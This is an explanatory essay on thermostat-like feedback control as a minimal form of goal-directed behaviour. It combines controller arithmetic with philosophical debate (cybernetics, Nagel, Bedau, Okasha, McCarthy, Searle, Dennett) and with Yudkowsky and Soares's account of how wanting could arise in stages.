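# Thermostat-like feedback control as the simplest form of goal-directed behaviour

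## How a thermostat works, and the claim that it is a first step towards wanting

Feedback control is a way of holding a quantity near a target. A device measures the quantity, compares the measurement with the target and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers also call this negative feedback, because the action opposes the deviation. The household thermostat is the standard example. Cruise control in a car, the float valve in a toilet cistern and many chemical processes inside living cells work on the same principle.

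Feedback control has drawn attention outside engineering because a feedback controller behaves, in a small way, as if it had a purpose. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat brings the temperature back up. Since the 1940s, writers on biology, philosophy and artificial intelligence have used such devices to ask what it takes for a thing to have a goal. Some treat the thermostat as the first step towards wanting something, while others say it has no goal, or none of its own.

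### The parts of the loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, begins with a gas furnace and its thermostat. The room temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop keeps near a target, and a sensor measures it. The target, which may be one value or a range, is the set point, and the difference between the set point and the measured value is the error. A controller turns the error into a command, and an actuator (here the furnace with its gas valve) carries it out. Heat leaking through the walls and roof is a disturbance, an outside influence that would change the temperature if the controller did nothing. The loop is closed because the furnace changes the temperature that the sensor measures.

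In a bimetallic thermostat, a single strip both measures the temperature and compares it with the set point. The strip is made of two metals joined face to face, which expand by different amounts as they warm. This makes the strip curl, and at a certain curvature it trips a switch. The device does not store the temperature as a number or perform a subtraction. The curvature at which the switch trips is the set point, and the distance the strip still has to bend serves as the error.

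A switch gives the heater only two settings, full power and off. This is on-off control, the simplest form of feedback control according to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*. Almost all domestic thermostats use it. Their makers set the switch-on temperature slightly below the switch-off temperature. Without this gap, called hysteresis, small fluctuations in the reading would keep switching the heater on and off. Because of the gap, the room never quite settles at one temperature, but cools, warms up past the setting, and cools again.

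A feedback loop controls only what its sensor measures. Pearson gives the example of a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study sits uncomfortably cold. The householder had the whole house in mind, but the thermostat controls only the temperature at its spot on the living room wall.

### One house under several controllers

Some arithmetic shows how much feedback achieves and where its plainest version falls short. Take a house that loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree Celsius by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

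heater power = 0.2 × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

Without feedback, a heater fixed at 4 kW keeps the house 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. When it is 0 °C outside, the house is at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to −10 °C, the house also cools by ten degrees, to 10 °C. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the heater receives no measurement of the room's temperature.

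Now suppose an on-off thermostat set to 20 °C controls an 8 kW heater. Keeping the house at 20 °C takes 4 kW on the milder day and 6 kW on the colder one, so the heater runs about half the time on the milder day and about three-quarters of the time on the colder one. The room cycles around the same temperature on both days.

A proportional controller avoids the cycling by making the heater's power depend smoothly on the error. Let it supply 1 kW for every degree by which the room is below 20 °C. The balance is then

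20 − T = 0.2 × (T − outdoor temperature)

which gives an indoor temperature T of about 16.7 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and 15 °C when it is −10 °C outside. The ten-degree fall outdoors now costs 1.7 degrees indoors, a sixth of what it cost before. But the house never reaches 20 °C on either day. It can't, because this controller supplies heat only in return for error. At exactly 20 °C the heater would be off and the house would start to cool. To get 3.3 kW out of the heater, the room has to be 3.3 degrees too cold.

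The factor of six comes from the loop gain, which measures how strongly the loop responds to an error. Each degree of error adds 1 kW of heating, and each kilowatt warms this house by 5 degrees, so the loop gain is 5. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, derive the general rule that proportional control leaves a fraction 1/(1 + loop gain) of the original error. On the milder day the unheated house would be 20 degrees below its set point, so the remaining error is a sixth of that, or 3.3 degrees.

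Raising the gain shrinks the offset. At 5 kW per degree, the same house would settle at 19.2 °C and 18.8 °C. But the gain can't be raised indefinitely. In an example from Åström and Murray, raising it from 1 to 5 cuts the remaining error from 50 to 17 per cent but makes the system oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

Integral action removes the offset by adding up the error over time and using the total to set part of the heater's power. Suppose the controller supplies 1 kW per degree of present error, as before, plus 0.5 kW for every degree-hour of accumulated error (one degree-hour being one degree too cold for one hour). While the room is below 20 °C, the total grows, and so does the power it adds. If the room overshoots, the error turns negative and the total shrinks. On the milder day, the system settles with the total at 8 degree-hours. The present error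 is then zero, but the total keeps the heater at 4 kW, which is what the house needs at 20 °C. When the weather turns colder, the room dips below 20 °C for a while, the total climbs to 12 degree-hours, the heater reaches 6 kW, and the room returns to 20 °C.

The system cannot settle with any error left over, because the error would keep changing the total, and with it the heater's power. Åström and Murray point out that this holds for any kind of process, provided that a steady state exists. The heater must also have enough power. With a limit of 5 kW, the house on the colder day would stall at 15 °C even as the total kept climbing.

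| Controller | Indoors at 0 °C outside | Indoors at −10 °C outside | Fall indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4 kW, no feedback | 20.0 °C | 10.0 °C | 10.0 °C |
| Proportional, 1 kW per degree | 16.7 °C | 15.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Proportional, 5 kW per degree | 19.2 °C | 18.8 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Proportional plus integral | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C | none |

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell distinguished the two kinds of control in *On Governors* in 1868. He separated "moderators", which reduce a disturbance to a machine's speed, from true governors, which bring the speed back to its normal value. A governor in his sense moves a further part that keeps increasing the resistance for as long as the machine runs too fast. The James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015) equates these with what are now called proportional and integral action, and notes that James Watt's flying-ball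 device for steam engines was strictly a moderator.

None of this involves foresight, so very good regulation is poor evidence that a system looks ahead. A controller with proportional and integral terms responds to present and past errors, and Åström and Murray state that it does not predict the system's future state. They cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4 per cent of the controllers were of this type. Another 3.7 per cent added a term that extrapolates the error in a straight line, and only 1.9 per cent were more advanced.

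### The claim in "The Road to Wanting"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the thermostat in *The Road to Wanting* to explain how something like wanting could arise in stages from simple machinery. The piece is part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that artificial superintelligence would destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a rock rolling down a hill. A physicist might say casually that the rock "wants" to be nearer the centre of the Earth, but they don't count this as wanting even in a loose sense. They would begin to if the rock repeatedly changed course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines on the way down. The rock lacks steering, which means bringing about the same result from many starting points and despite disturbances.

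A house thermostat shows a little goal-directed behaviour. In their example, it turns on the heat below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, which keeps the house between those temperatures in a fairly wide variety of conditions. They call such processes, which they also find throughout biochemistry, "just the first step in the journey to full-fledged steering". A thermostat does not predict the consequences of its actions, search for a good action, or learn from the results. If its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it keeps heating. The later steps they describe, illustrated by wasps and beavers, add some of these abilities.

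The strength of the claim depends on what "want" means. In the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something when it behaves as though it does, by which they mean that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They leave open whether it has anything like human desires or feelings. A thermostat meets this description only in part, because it corrects for cold weather but anticipates nothing. That fits their view that wanting comes in degrees.

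They also use "steering" more broadly than a thermostat requires. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, counts planning, decision-making and design as steering, and stresses that skill at steering does not determine the destination. For example, the integral controller in the house above would hold 12 °C just as well as 20 °C.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". It argues that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is a property of the system's training and gives no evidence of independent agency. The objection is weak when applied to a thermostat, because the mechanism is completely known and "it holds the house at 20 °C" is a true and testable summary of what the mechanism does. The objection is stronger against the later part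 of the book, which, on the post's reading, moves from a cautious "as though" to a superintelligence with preferences and self-interest. The reasons for speaking of a thermostat's goal don't justify that move without further argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the thermostat from its designer. The engineer who built it predicted what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F, but the thermostat itself made no such prediction. They compare this to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its builders wanted fame and promotion, while the machine searched through chess moves.

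### Enough, required, or first

"Feedback is the first step towards wanting" can mean that feedback is enough for a minimal goal, that every goal requires feedback, or that feedback comes before more elaborate abilities. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Whether feedback is enough depends mostly on what "goal" means. If a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards, then a working thermostat has one, and the claim is nearly true by definition. People who reject the claim usually mean more by "goal". *Machine wanting* (2013), a paper in the philosophy of biology, holds that wants are physical things and that no machine of pure logic will ever have them. It looks instead for a physical structure common to all goal-directed systems, a nested structure in which a smaller entity moves inside something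 larger. On such a view, a diagram of sensor, set point and actuator could not by itself show whether a system has a goal.

In the classic statement of the view, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote in 1943 that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". They reasoned that reaching a goal requires some signals from the goal, at some time, to direct the behaviour. This seems too weak to support their conclusion, because they also count behaviour as free of feedback when no signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A marksman who aims once and fires has had a signal from the target, but nothing corrects the bullet in flight.

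A heater can also keep a room at exactly 20 °C in all weather without feedback, using only an outdoor thermometer. It supplies 0.2 kW for every degree the outside air is below 20 °C, which engineers call feedforward. This works as long as the house loses 0.2 kW per degree and nothing else interferes. If an open window raises the loss to 0.25 kW per degree, then at 0 °C outside the heater still supplies 4 kW and the room falls to 16 °C. The integral controller would have raised the output to 5 kW and held 20 °C without any information about the window. So feedback seems to be a practical necessity where a system meets disturbances that nobody measured or foresaw, as in most real situations, but not every goal requires it.

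Feedback might be a first step in at least three senses. It might be the simplest mechanism that steers towards a goal, it might have evolved before planning, or it might appear earliest when a neural network is trained.

There is a strong case that feedback control is the simplest form of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat needs only a bimetallic strip and a switch, and in the float valve, which Pearson traces to antiquity, the sensor and the actuator are one piece. A timer is simpler, but it isn't goal-directed because it doesn't adjust its action in response to the result.

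The simplest form of goal-directed behaviour did not necessarily evolve first. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that thermostat-like processes are everywhere in living things, and such widespread processes may well be ancient, but how common they are today doesn't show when they evolved. Evidence for that has to come from organisms and from comparing their lineages. The history of technology can't provide it, because humans were already able to plan when they invented thermostats. Around 1620, for example, the inventor Cornelis Drebbel built a furnace that regulated its own temperature so that he could hatch chicken eggs.

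To show that a network learns feedback control before it learns prediction or planning, researchers have to examine it at successive points in its training, and the order may depend on what the training rewards. Developers train language models to predict text before they train them to carry out tasks, so there is no reason to assume that these models learn feedback control first.

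## What separates pursuing a goal from coming to rest

A thermostat brings a cold room back to a set temperature. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, yet hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. If returning to the same state were enough to count as having a goal, pendulums, rivers and most other things that settle down would have goals too, and we would learn very little about a thermostat by calling it goal-directed. Since the 1940s, philosophers and scientists have looked for a further condition that the thermostat meets and the marble doesn't.

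### The classification of 1943

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first separated active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They classed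 a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but not a clock, because a clock's orderly motion leads to no particular final condition.

They next divided purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback, such as the torpedo's, and behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. They reserved the old word "teleological", meaning directed towards an end, for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They then divided teleological behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows a stimulus towards the current position of its source, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The thermostat, which is not among their examples, belongs with the amoeba because it doesn't predict.

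The proposal removed an old objection to teleology. Scientists had distrusted explanations by purpose because they seemed to make a later event, the goal, the cause of an earlier one. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the action, so no backward causation is needed.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that this definition admits too much, and the wording supports his objection. Every movement that ends leaves the object in some such relation, and the word "interpreted" allows any such relation to count as a goal. Every active movement that ends is therefore purposeful, including that of a clock that happens to run down at midnight. Rosenblueth and colleagues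 excluded clocks by saying that there is no final condition towards which a clock's movement "strives", but that word already contains the idea of purpose they set out to define.

Requiring negative feedback mostly separates pursuing a goal from coming to rest. A clock that is going to stop at ten to twelve, for example, does nothing to delay stopping until midnight. The requirement still leaves some room for interpretation, because the error is the gap between the present state and whatever final state an observer takes to be the purpose. This is a minor problem for a thermostat, because the set point is a feature of the device and anyone can turn the dial and see whether the room temperature follows.

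The goal can also differ from what the designer wanted. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon organised to kill innocent people, although its designer did not intend this.

### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961) tried to define goal-directed behaviour without using words like "goal" or "purpose". Their work produced two notions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts, and persistent because it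 adjusts its flight when the prey moves. A system with both properties steers, which makes it goal-directed in the weak sense.

Suppose that a change in one part of a system would, by itself, take the system out of some state G. Nagel called the system "directively organized" towards G if its other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. In a heated house, for example, the furnace runs for longer when a draught carries off more heat. On Nagel's account, a system is more directively organized the wider the range of changes for which it can compensate.

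A system can reach the same outcome from different starting points, and despite disturbances, without pursuing a goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* uses the example of a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if a finger knocks it away. A damped pendulum also returns to rest after each gust of wind. River water reaches the sea from many springs, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over. But in a closed basin such as the Dead Sea's, it collects and evaporates. The water therefore reliably reaches lower ground, which usually, but not always, leads to the sea.

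A buffered solution, which resists changes in acidity, is harder to classify. Take a litre of water containing 0.1 mol each of acetic acid and acetate, with a pH of about 4.76. Adding 0.01 mol of strong acid lowers the pH to about 4.67, whereas the same amount would lower the pH of pure water from 7 to 2. The solution compensates for most of the disturbance, but its pH never returns to 4.76.

| System | After one brief disturbance | If the disturbance continues | Energy for the correction |
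|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Rolls back to the bottom | Rests off-centre while the bowl is tilted | The push that displaced it |
| Damped pendulum | Hangs straight again | Hangs about 6° off in a wind with a tenth of the bob's weight in force | The push that displaced it |
| River | Runs downhill by another route | Pools behind the obstacle until it spills | The height of the water |
| Buffered solution | Stays slightly more acid | Grows more acid, quickly once the acetate runs out | The reaction with the added acid |
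| House with a thermostat | Returns to the set range | Stays in the range up to the heater's limit | The furnace's fuel |

Even a house without a thermostat passes. Take the house from the earlier arithmetic, with its heat loss of 0.2 kW per degree, and let C be the heat that warms it by one degree. With the heating off, its temperature T obeys

C × rate of change of T = −0.2 × (T − outdoor temperature)

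so it settles at the outdoor temperature from any starting point, and does so again after someone has briefly run a fan heater in it. With the proportional controller of 1 kW per degree, the equation becomes

C × rate of change of T = −1.2 × (T − resting temperature)

where the resting temperature is the one at which the house settles under that controller. The two equations have the same form. The controlled house recovers six times as fast, and changes in the weather move its resting temperature only a sixth as far. These are differences of degree. Persistence and plasticity can't by themselves show that one house contains a controller and the other doesn't.

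### Nagel's independence requirement

Nagel accepted that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous, so he required the variables that govern the behaviour to be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Read this way, the requirement excludes the marble in the bowl, because the marble's position determines the force pulling it back, and that force can't be changed separately without changing the bowl, the marble or gravity. The thermostat meets the requirement because the furnace can be on or off at any room temperature, and only the thermostat ties the two together.

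Bedau tries out several more exact versions and argues that each draws the line in the wrong place:

- *At least two independent variables govern the system.* A pendulum on a rubber band meets this condition, because the air temperature alters its length independently of gravity. It has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.
- *At least two independent forces restore the system.* A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets this one.
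- *The restoring forces are also coordinated.* This excludes the magnetic pendulum. But it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of mammals' blood near 90 per cent, since each responds to the blood and neither responds to the other.
- *The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces.* This excludes the pendulums along with every regulator that works, because a working regulator matches its correction to the disturbance.

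Nagel's last version allows for that match, provided that the system itself brings it about. His example is a steam engine's governor. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of its arms. Bedau answers that one can dismantle a bowl too. If the bowl is shattered, nothing balances the forces on the marble, so that balance also depended on the structure of the system.

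This last objection is weaker than the others. Unhooking a governor still leaves two quantities that can vary separately, the position of its arms and the engine's speed. Breaking the bowl removes the restoring force, so no force is left to vary separately. A fairer test would cut the link and keep both ends, and the marble fails it. But a weight on a spring passes. Once the spring is unhooked, its length and the weight's position can vary separately, yet a weight on a spring is as clear a case of coming to rest as a pendulum.

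Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour helps here. The marble, the pendulum and the weight return using energy that the push put in. A cold night puts no heat into a house, so the heat has to come from the furnace's fuel, and the thermostat's signal only determines how much. A power supply isn't enough without the signal. A light ball in the upward jet of a hair dryer drifts back to the middle after a nudge, using energy from the fan, but the fan's output doesn't change when the ball strays. Unlike the others, the thermostat seems to have both a separate supply of energy and an error signal that adjusts it.

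Whether a system counts as active depends on where one draws its boundary. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a plant, which looks passive if one traces its energy to the sun and active if one counts the energy it has stored. Similarly, a wall thermostat produces no heat, and only the heating system as a whole is active. Finding the feedback signal also requires looking inside the system, which *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) left out of its method.

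### Goals that a system never reaches

Definitions based on reaching an outcome have trouble with failed attempts. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves describe a machine that homes in on a moving light but can overshoot and overcorrect in growing swings until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar damage whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth. The patient is plainly trying to drink the water, even though he spills it.

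Behaviour can be directed at a goal it never reaches. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is after a mouse, so a definition that requires behaviour to reach its goal despite disturbances would wrongly exclude this case. Without that requirement, however, the crouching is as consistent with seeking a bird or a bowl of cream as with seeking a mouse, so the behaviour no longer determines which of them is the goal.

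A thermostat can be in the same position. With a 5 kW heater, the house stalls at 15 °C on the colder day whether the dial is set to 18 °C or 20 °C, and the thermostat behaves identically at both settings. We can still tell from the mechanism which temperature is the goal, because the strip trips at a different curvature for each setting. The thermostat's goal is also a temperature, not an object, so it can be out of reach but can't be missing in the way the mouse is.

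The usual reply to Scheffler is that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that definitions based on what would have happened face the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what a thing would do in given circumstances.

Suppose a cat is after a mouse, but its owner would produce some salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then abandon the mouse, so it is false that the cat would pursue a mouse if one appeared, even though it is after one now. Some radiator thermostats are designed to behave in a similar way. They shut the valve when the temperature drops suddenly, since this can be a sign of an open window. Such a device would not warm the room after a sharp drop, but it still has a set point.

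One can repair the definition by assuming that the system's inner properties stay fixed, but outside interference can still make it identify the wrong goal. For example, shadows might disorient a bird of prey so that it always wounds its prey and never kills it. Judged by what it would do, the bird's goal would be to wound, not to kill. A system can also behave as if it had a goal that it lacks. If a householder turns up a plain heater whenever the room feels cold, the room would warm up again after a cold spell, even though the heater has no set point.

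Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" does not fix the definition, because nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition is empty, since it then means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. If an obstacle is whatever frustrates the goal, the definition is circular.

This is a serious problem for a general definition of "goal-directed", but much less of one for claims about a particular thermostat. An engineer can say, without mentioning goals, that an 8 kW system will hold the house at 20 °C as long as the sensor reads correctly, the heater delivers its rated power, the house loses no more than 0.2 kW per degree, and the air outside stays above −20 °C.

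David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offered a more general reply. They proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases, which allows for exceptions. Tugby considers this one of the more promising proposals but notes that it faces its own triviality worry.

Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property, a kind of power, that explains what a system would do and need not be defined in those terms. A power can exist without ever producing its result, so the empty mousehole is no longer a puzzle. This does little to settle the case of the thermostat, because it leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be. Tugby grants that with a low threshold most or even all powers would count as goal-directed, in which case the marble would qualify too.

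### Value, basins and fields

Bedau concludes that the missing condition is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, whereas a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system because its movement benefits the animal. Bedau takes this to show that a system's causal dynamics alone can't determine whether it has a goal.

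On Bedau's account, a thermostat is part of a goal-directed system because it benefits the people in the house. The goal then seems to belong more to the household than to the device, which supports the claim that a thermostat has no goal of its own. But a thermostat that goes on heating a derelict house measures, compares and corrects as before, while benefiting nobody. The account seems to imply that it stopped being goal-directed when the last occupant left. That is an odd conclusion about how the thermostat operates, though it may be fair about its usefulness.

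*The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI alignment writer Alex Flint, by contrast defines optimisation by a system's dynamics alone. An optimising system tends to move from a wide basin of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, despite perturbations. This is close to plasticity and persistence, but makes the sizes of the two sets explicit. The marble counts as an optimising system, and so does the unheated house, which reaches the outdoor temperature from any starting temperature. The definition can still rank systems by how far a disturbance moves their target. When it gets ten degrees colder outside, the target of the unheated house moves by ten degrees, while that of a house under integral control doesn't move at all. The optimising system here is the house together with its heating, so the definition describes steering well but is a poor guide to whether the thermostat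 itself has a goal.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness and place the source of direction outside the object. They describe a goal-directed thing as a small entity inside a larger field that guides it, as light guides a sunflower. They accept that this makes a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its field. In their view, the rock lacks agency because agency requires both the fields and the parts they guide to be within the thing itself.

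Babcock and McShea's main evidence comes from dung beetles, which use the polarised light of the sky to walk away from a dung pile in a straight line. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. Babcock and McShea infer that no internal mechanism could supply the guidance. The experiment does show that the beetle needs a signal from outside, but every feedback controller needs one, and a thermostat with a broken sensor can't regulate temperature either. The experiment doesn't show that the goal is in the sky, because the same light would serve a beetle walking in any other direction. Something in the beetle has to fix which direction it keeps, just as a thermostat holds its own set point while taking its reading from the air. Field theory therefore fits the falling rock better than it fits the thermostat.

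### Three senses of "goal" in biology

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes three uses of it. Biologists attribute goals to processes that reliably reach an endpoint, such as a salmon's return to its natal stream or the growth of a tadpole into a frog. Researchers who study animal minds call behaviour goal-directed when it results from a mental representation of the goal. Evolutionary biologists treat organisms as if they were agents pursuing survival and reproduction, for example when they say that a female rat kills malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive. The thermostat is a candidate only for the first use, so whether a rat acts on what it knows and wants has no bearing on whether a thermostat has a goal.

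Okasha doubts that the first use picks out a natural kind, a class whose members share a real underlying nature. Knowing how a tadpole develops doesn't explain how a salmon finds its stream, and people are prone to see purposes where there are none. In a passage that *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes, Nagel calls it an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. He recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

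Feedback control may well be a real kind even if "goal-directed" is a loose label, because loop gain and integral action explain the behaviour of a furnace, a steam engine and a boiler in the same way. But not everything with a goal needs feedback. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved programme makes a process goal-directed, and that feedback only improves its precision. Okasha rejects the programme as at best a metaphor. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The system can, for example, compare that state with its actual state and correct the difference. A thermostat does something very like this, if the curvature at which its strip trips a switch represents a temperature, but Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could literally represent anything.

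Okasha also discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that separates a behaviour's goal from its benefit. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, so light is the controlled variable. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely that the plankton avoid predators. In either case, an artificial lamp could lead them to hold the light steady but lose the benefit, much as the thermostat near the fire holds its setting while the study stays cold.

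## Does a thermostat have beliefs and desires of its own?

People often say that a thermostat turns on the heat because it thinks the room is too cold, though most of them would call this a figure of speech. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it can be more than that, in which case the thermostat would have a belief and a desire as well as a set point. Critics answer that talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing to a description of the mechanism. It is also unclear whether the belief and desire would be the thermostat's own, since one person designed it and another turns the dial.

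### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979) wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. In his view, the ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on at one degree below the setting, turns it off at one degree above, and changes nothing in between. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Each belief corresponds to a state of the device. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also need not understand the idea of "too cold", because we are the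 ones who put the belief into words.

McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, because he doesn't think there is a general formula for reading a belief off a machine's physical state. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as observations come in, and make the machine's behaviour look like an attempt to reach its goals. If a smaller set explains as much as a larger one, the smaller set is better. A stone gets no beliefs, because it does nothing that they would explain. McCarthy also finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, although a car is more complex than a thermostat.

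McCarthy concedes that engineers can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and that he makes the claim partly to provoke. But he sees some value in it, because thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the same three beliefs and one goal describe them all. Talk of beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck, so the hot water kept flowing. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, it helps a repairer to hear that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold, because that means the sensor is working.

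The vocabulary of feedback control does these jobs just as well. McCarthy could have asked whether a sensor was reading low or an actuator had jammed, and the terms "set point" and "error" apply to every thermostat, whatever its parts. His standard of legitimacy is also harder to meet than he suggests, because saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold conveys far less than saying the same of a woman. We can expect the woman to fetch a jumper, shut the window, or complain if asked, but all we can expect of the thermostat is that a switch will be in a certain position.

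### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacks McCarthy's claim, denying that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that people do. He acknowledges that he asserts this without argument. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He also argues that a science of the mind must distinguish minds from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if nearly everything has beliefs. He thinks we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

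Searle later called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration about computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes him recalling that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and that McCarthy gave the same three.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him. He ascribes beliefs only to systems that are best described that way, not to telephones and light switches. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will know what to expect. McCarthy compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. A number system should include them, even though nobody would need a number system just for empty sets and sets with one member.

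This answers the objection that beliefs would be everywhere, but it doesn't show that a thermostat's beliefs belong on the same scale as a person's. Zero and one count as numbers because they obey the same arithmetic as other numbers. Human beliefs combine to produce new beliefs, but McCarthy himself says that a thermostat does no reasoning.

Searle's list of what real beliefs have only partly supports his case, though, because a thermostat has a rough counterpart to one item, direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. In the thermostat, the curvature of the strip follows the room's temperature, and the room's temperature follows the set point. Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the varieties of belief he also mentions, such as nervous, dogmatic or superstitious ones.

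### What a thermostat's states could be about

Dennett approached the question by distinguishing three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts it from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook can with a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing works as designed, and so can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

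Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, claimed that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues later formalised this idea. Dennett excluded lecterns, even though we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. His reason was that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and invented the belief and desire to fit.

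Dennett calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case, meaning that it barely qualifies. At first he grants it roughly six beliefs, about the room's temperature, whether the boiler is running, and the need to start the boiler when the room should be warmer. He then removes most of their content because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its remaining beliefs have placeholders for terms. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that to make the A more F it should do K.

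In a house, a thermostat's states are about whether the room is hot or cold and about turning on the boiler. If an engineer connected the same control mechanism to a gauge and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank. Its states would then be about whether the tank is full or empty and about opening the valve. With other connections, it could regulate the speed of a train. Nothing inside the mechanism determines whether its states are about a room, a tank or a train.

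Dennett then adds to the device one piece at a time. He gives it a second way of learning about the temperature, an eye that can recognise people huddled up and shivering. He adds an ear, so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The device now also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

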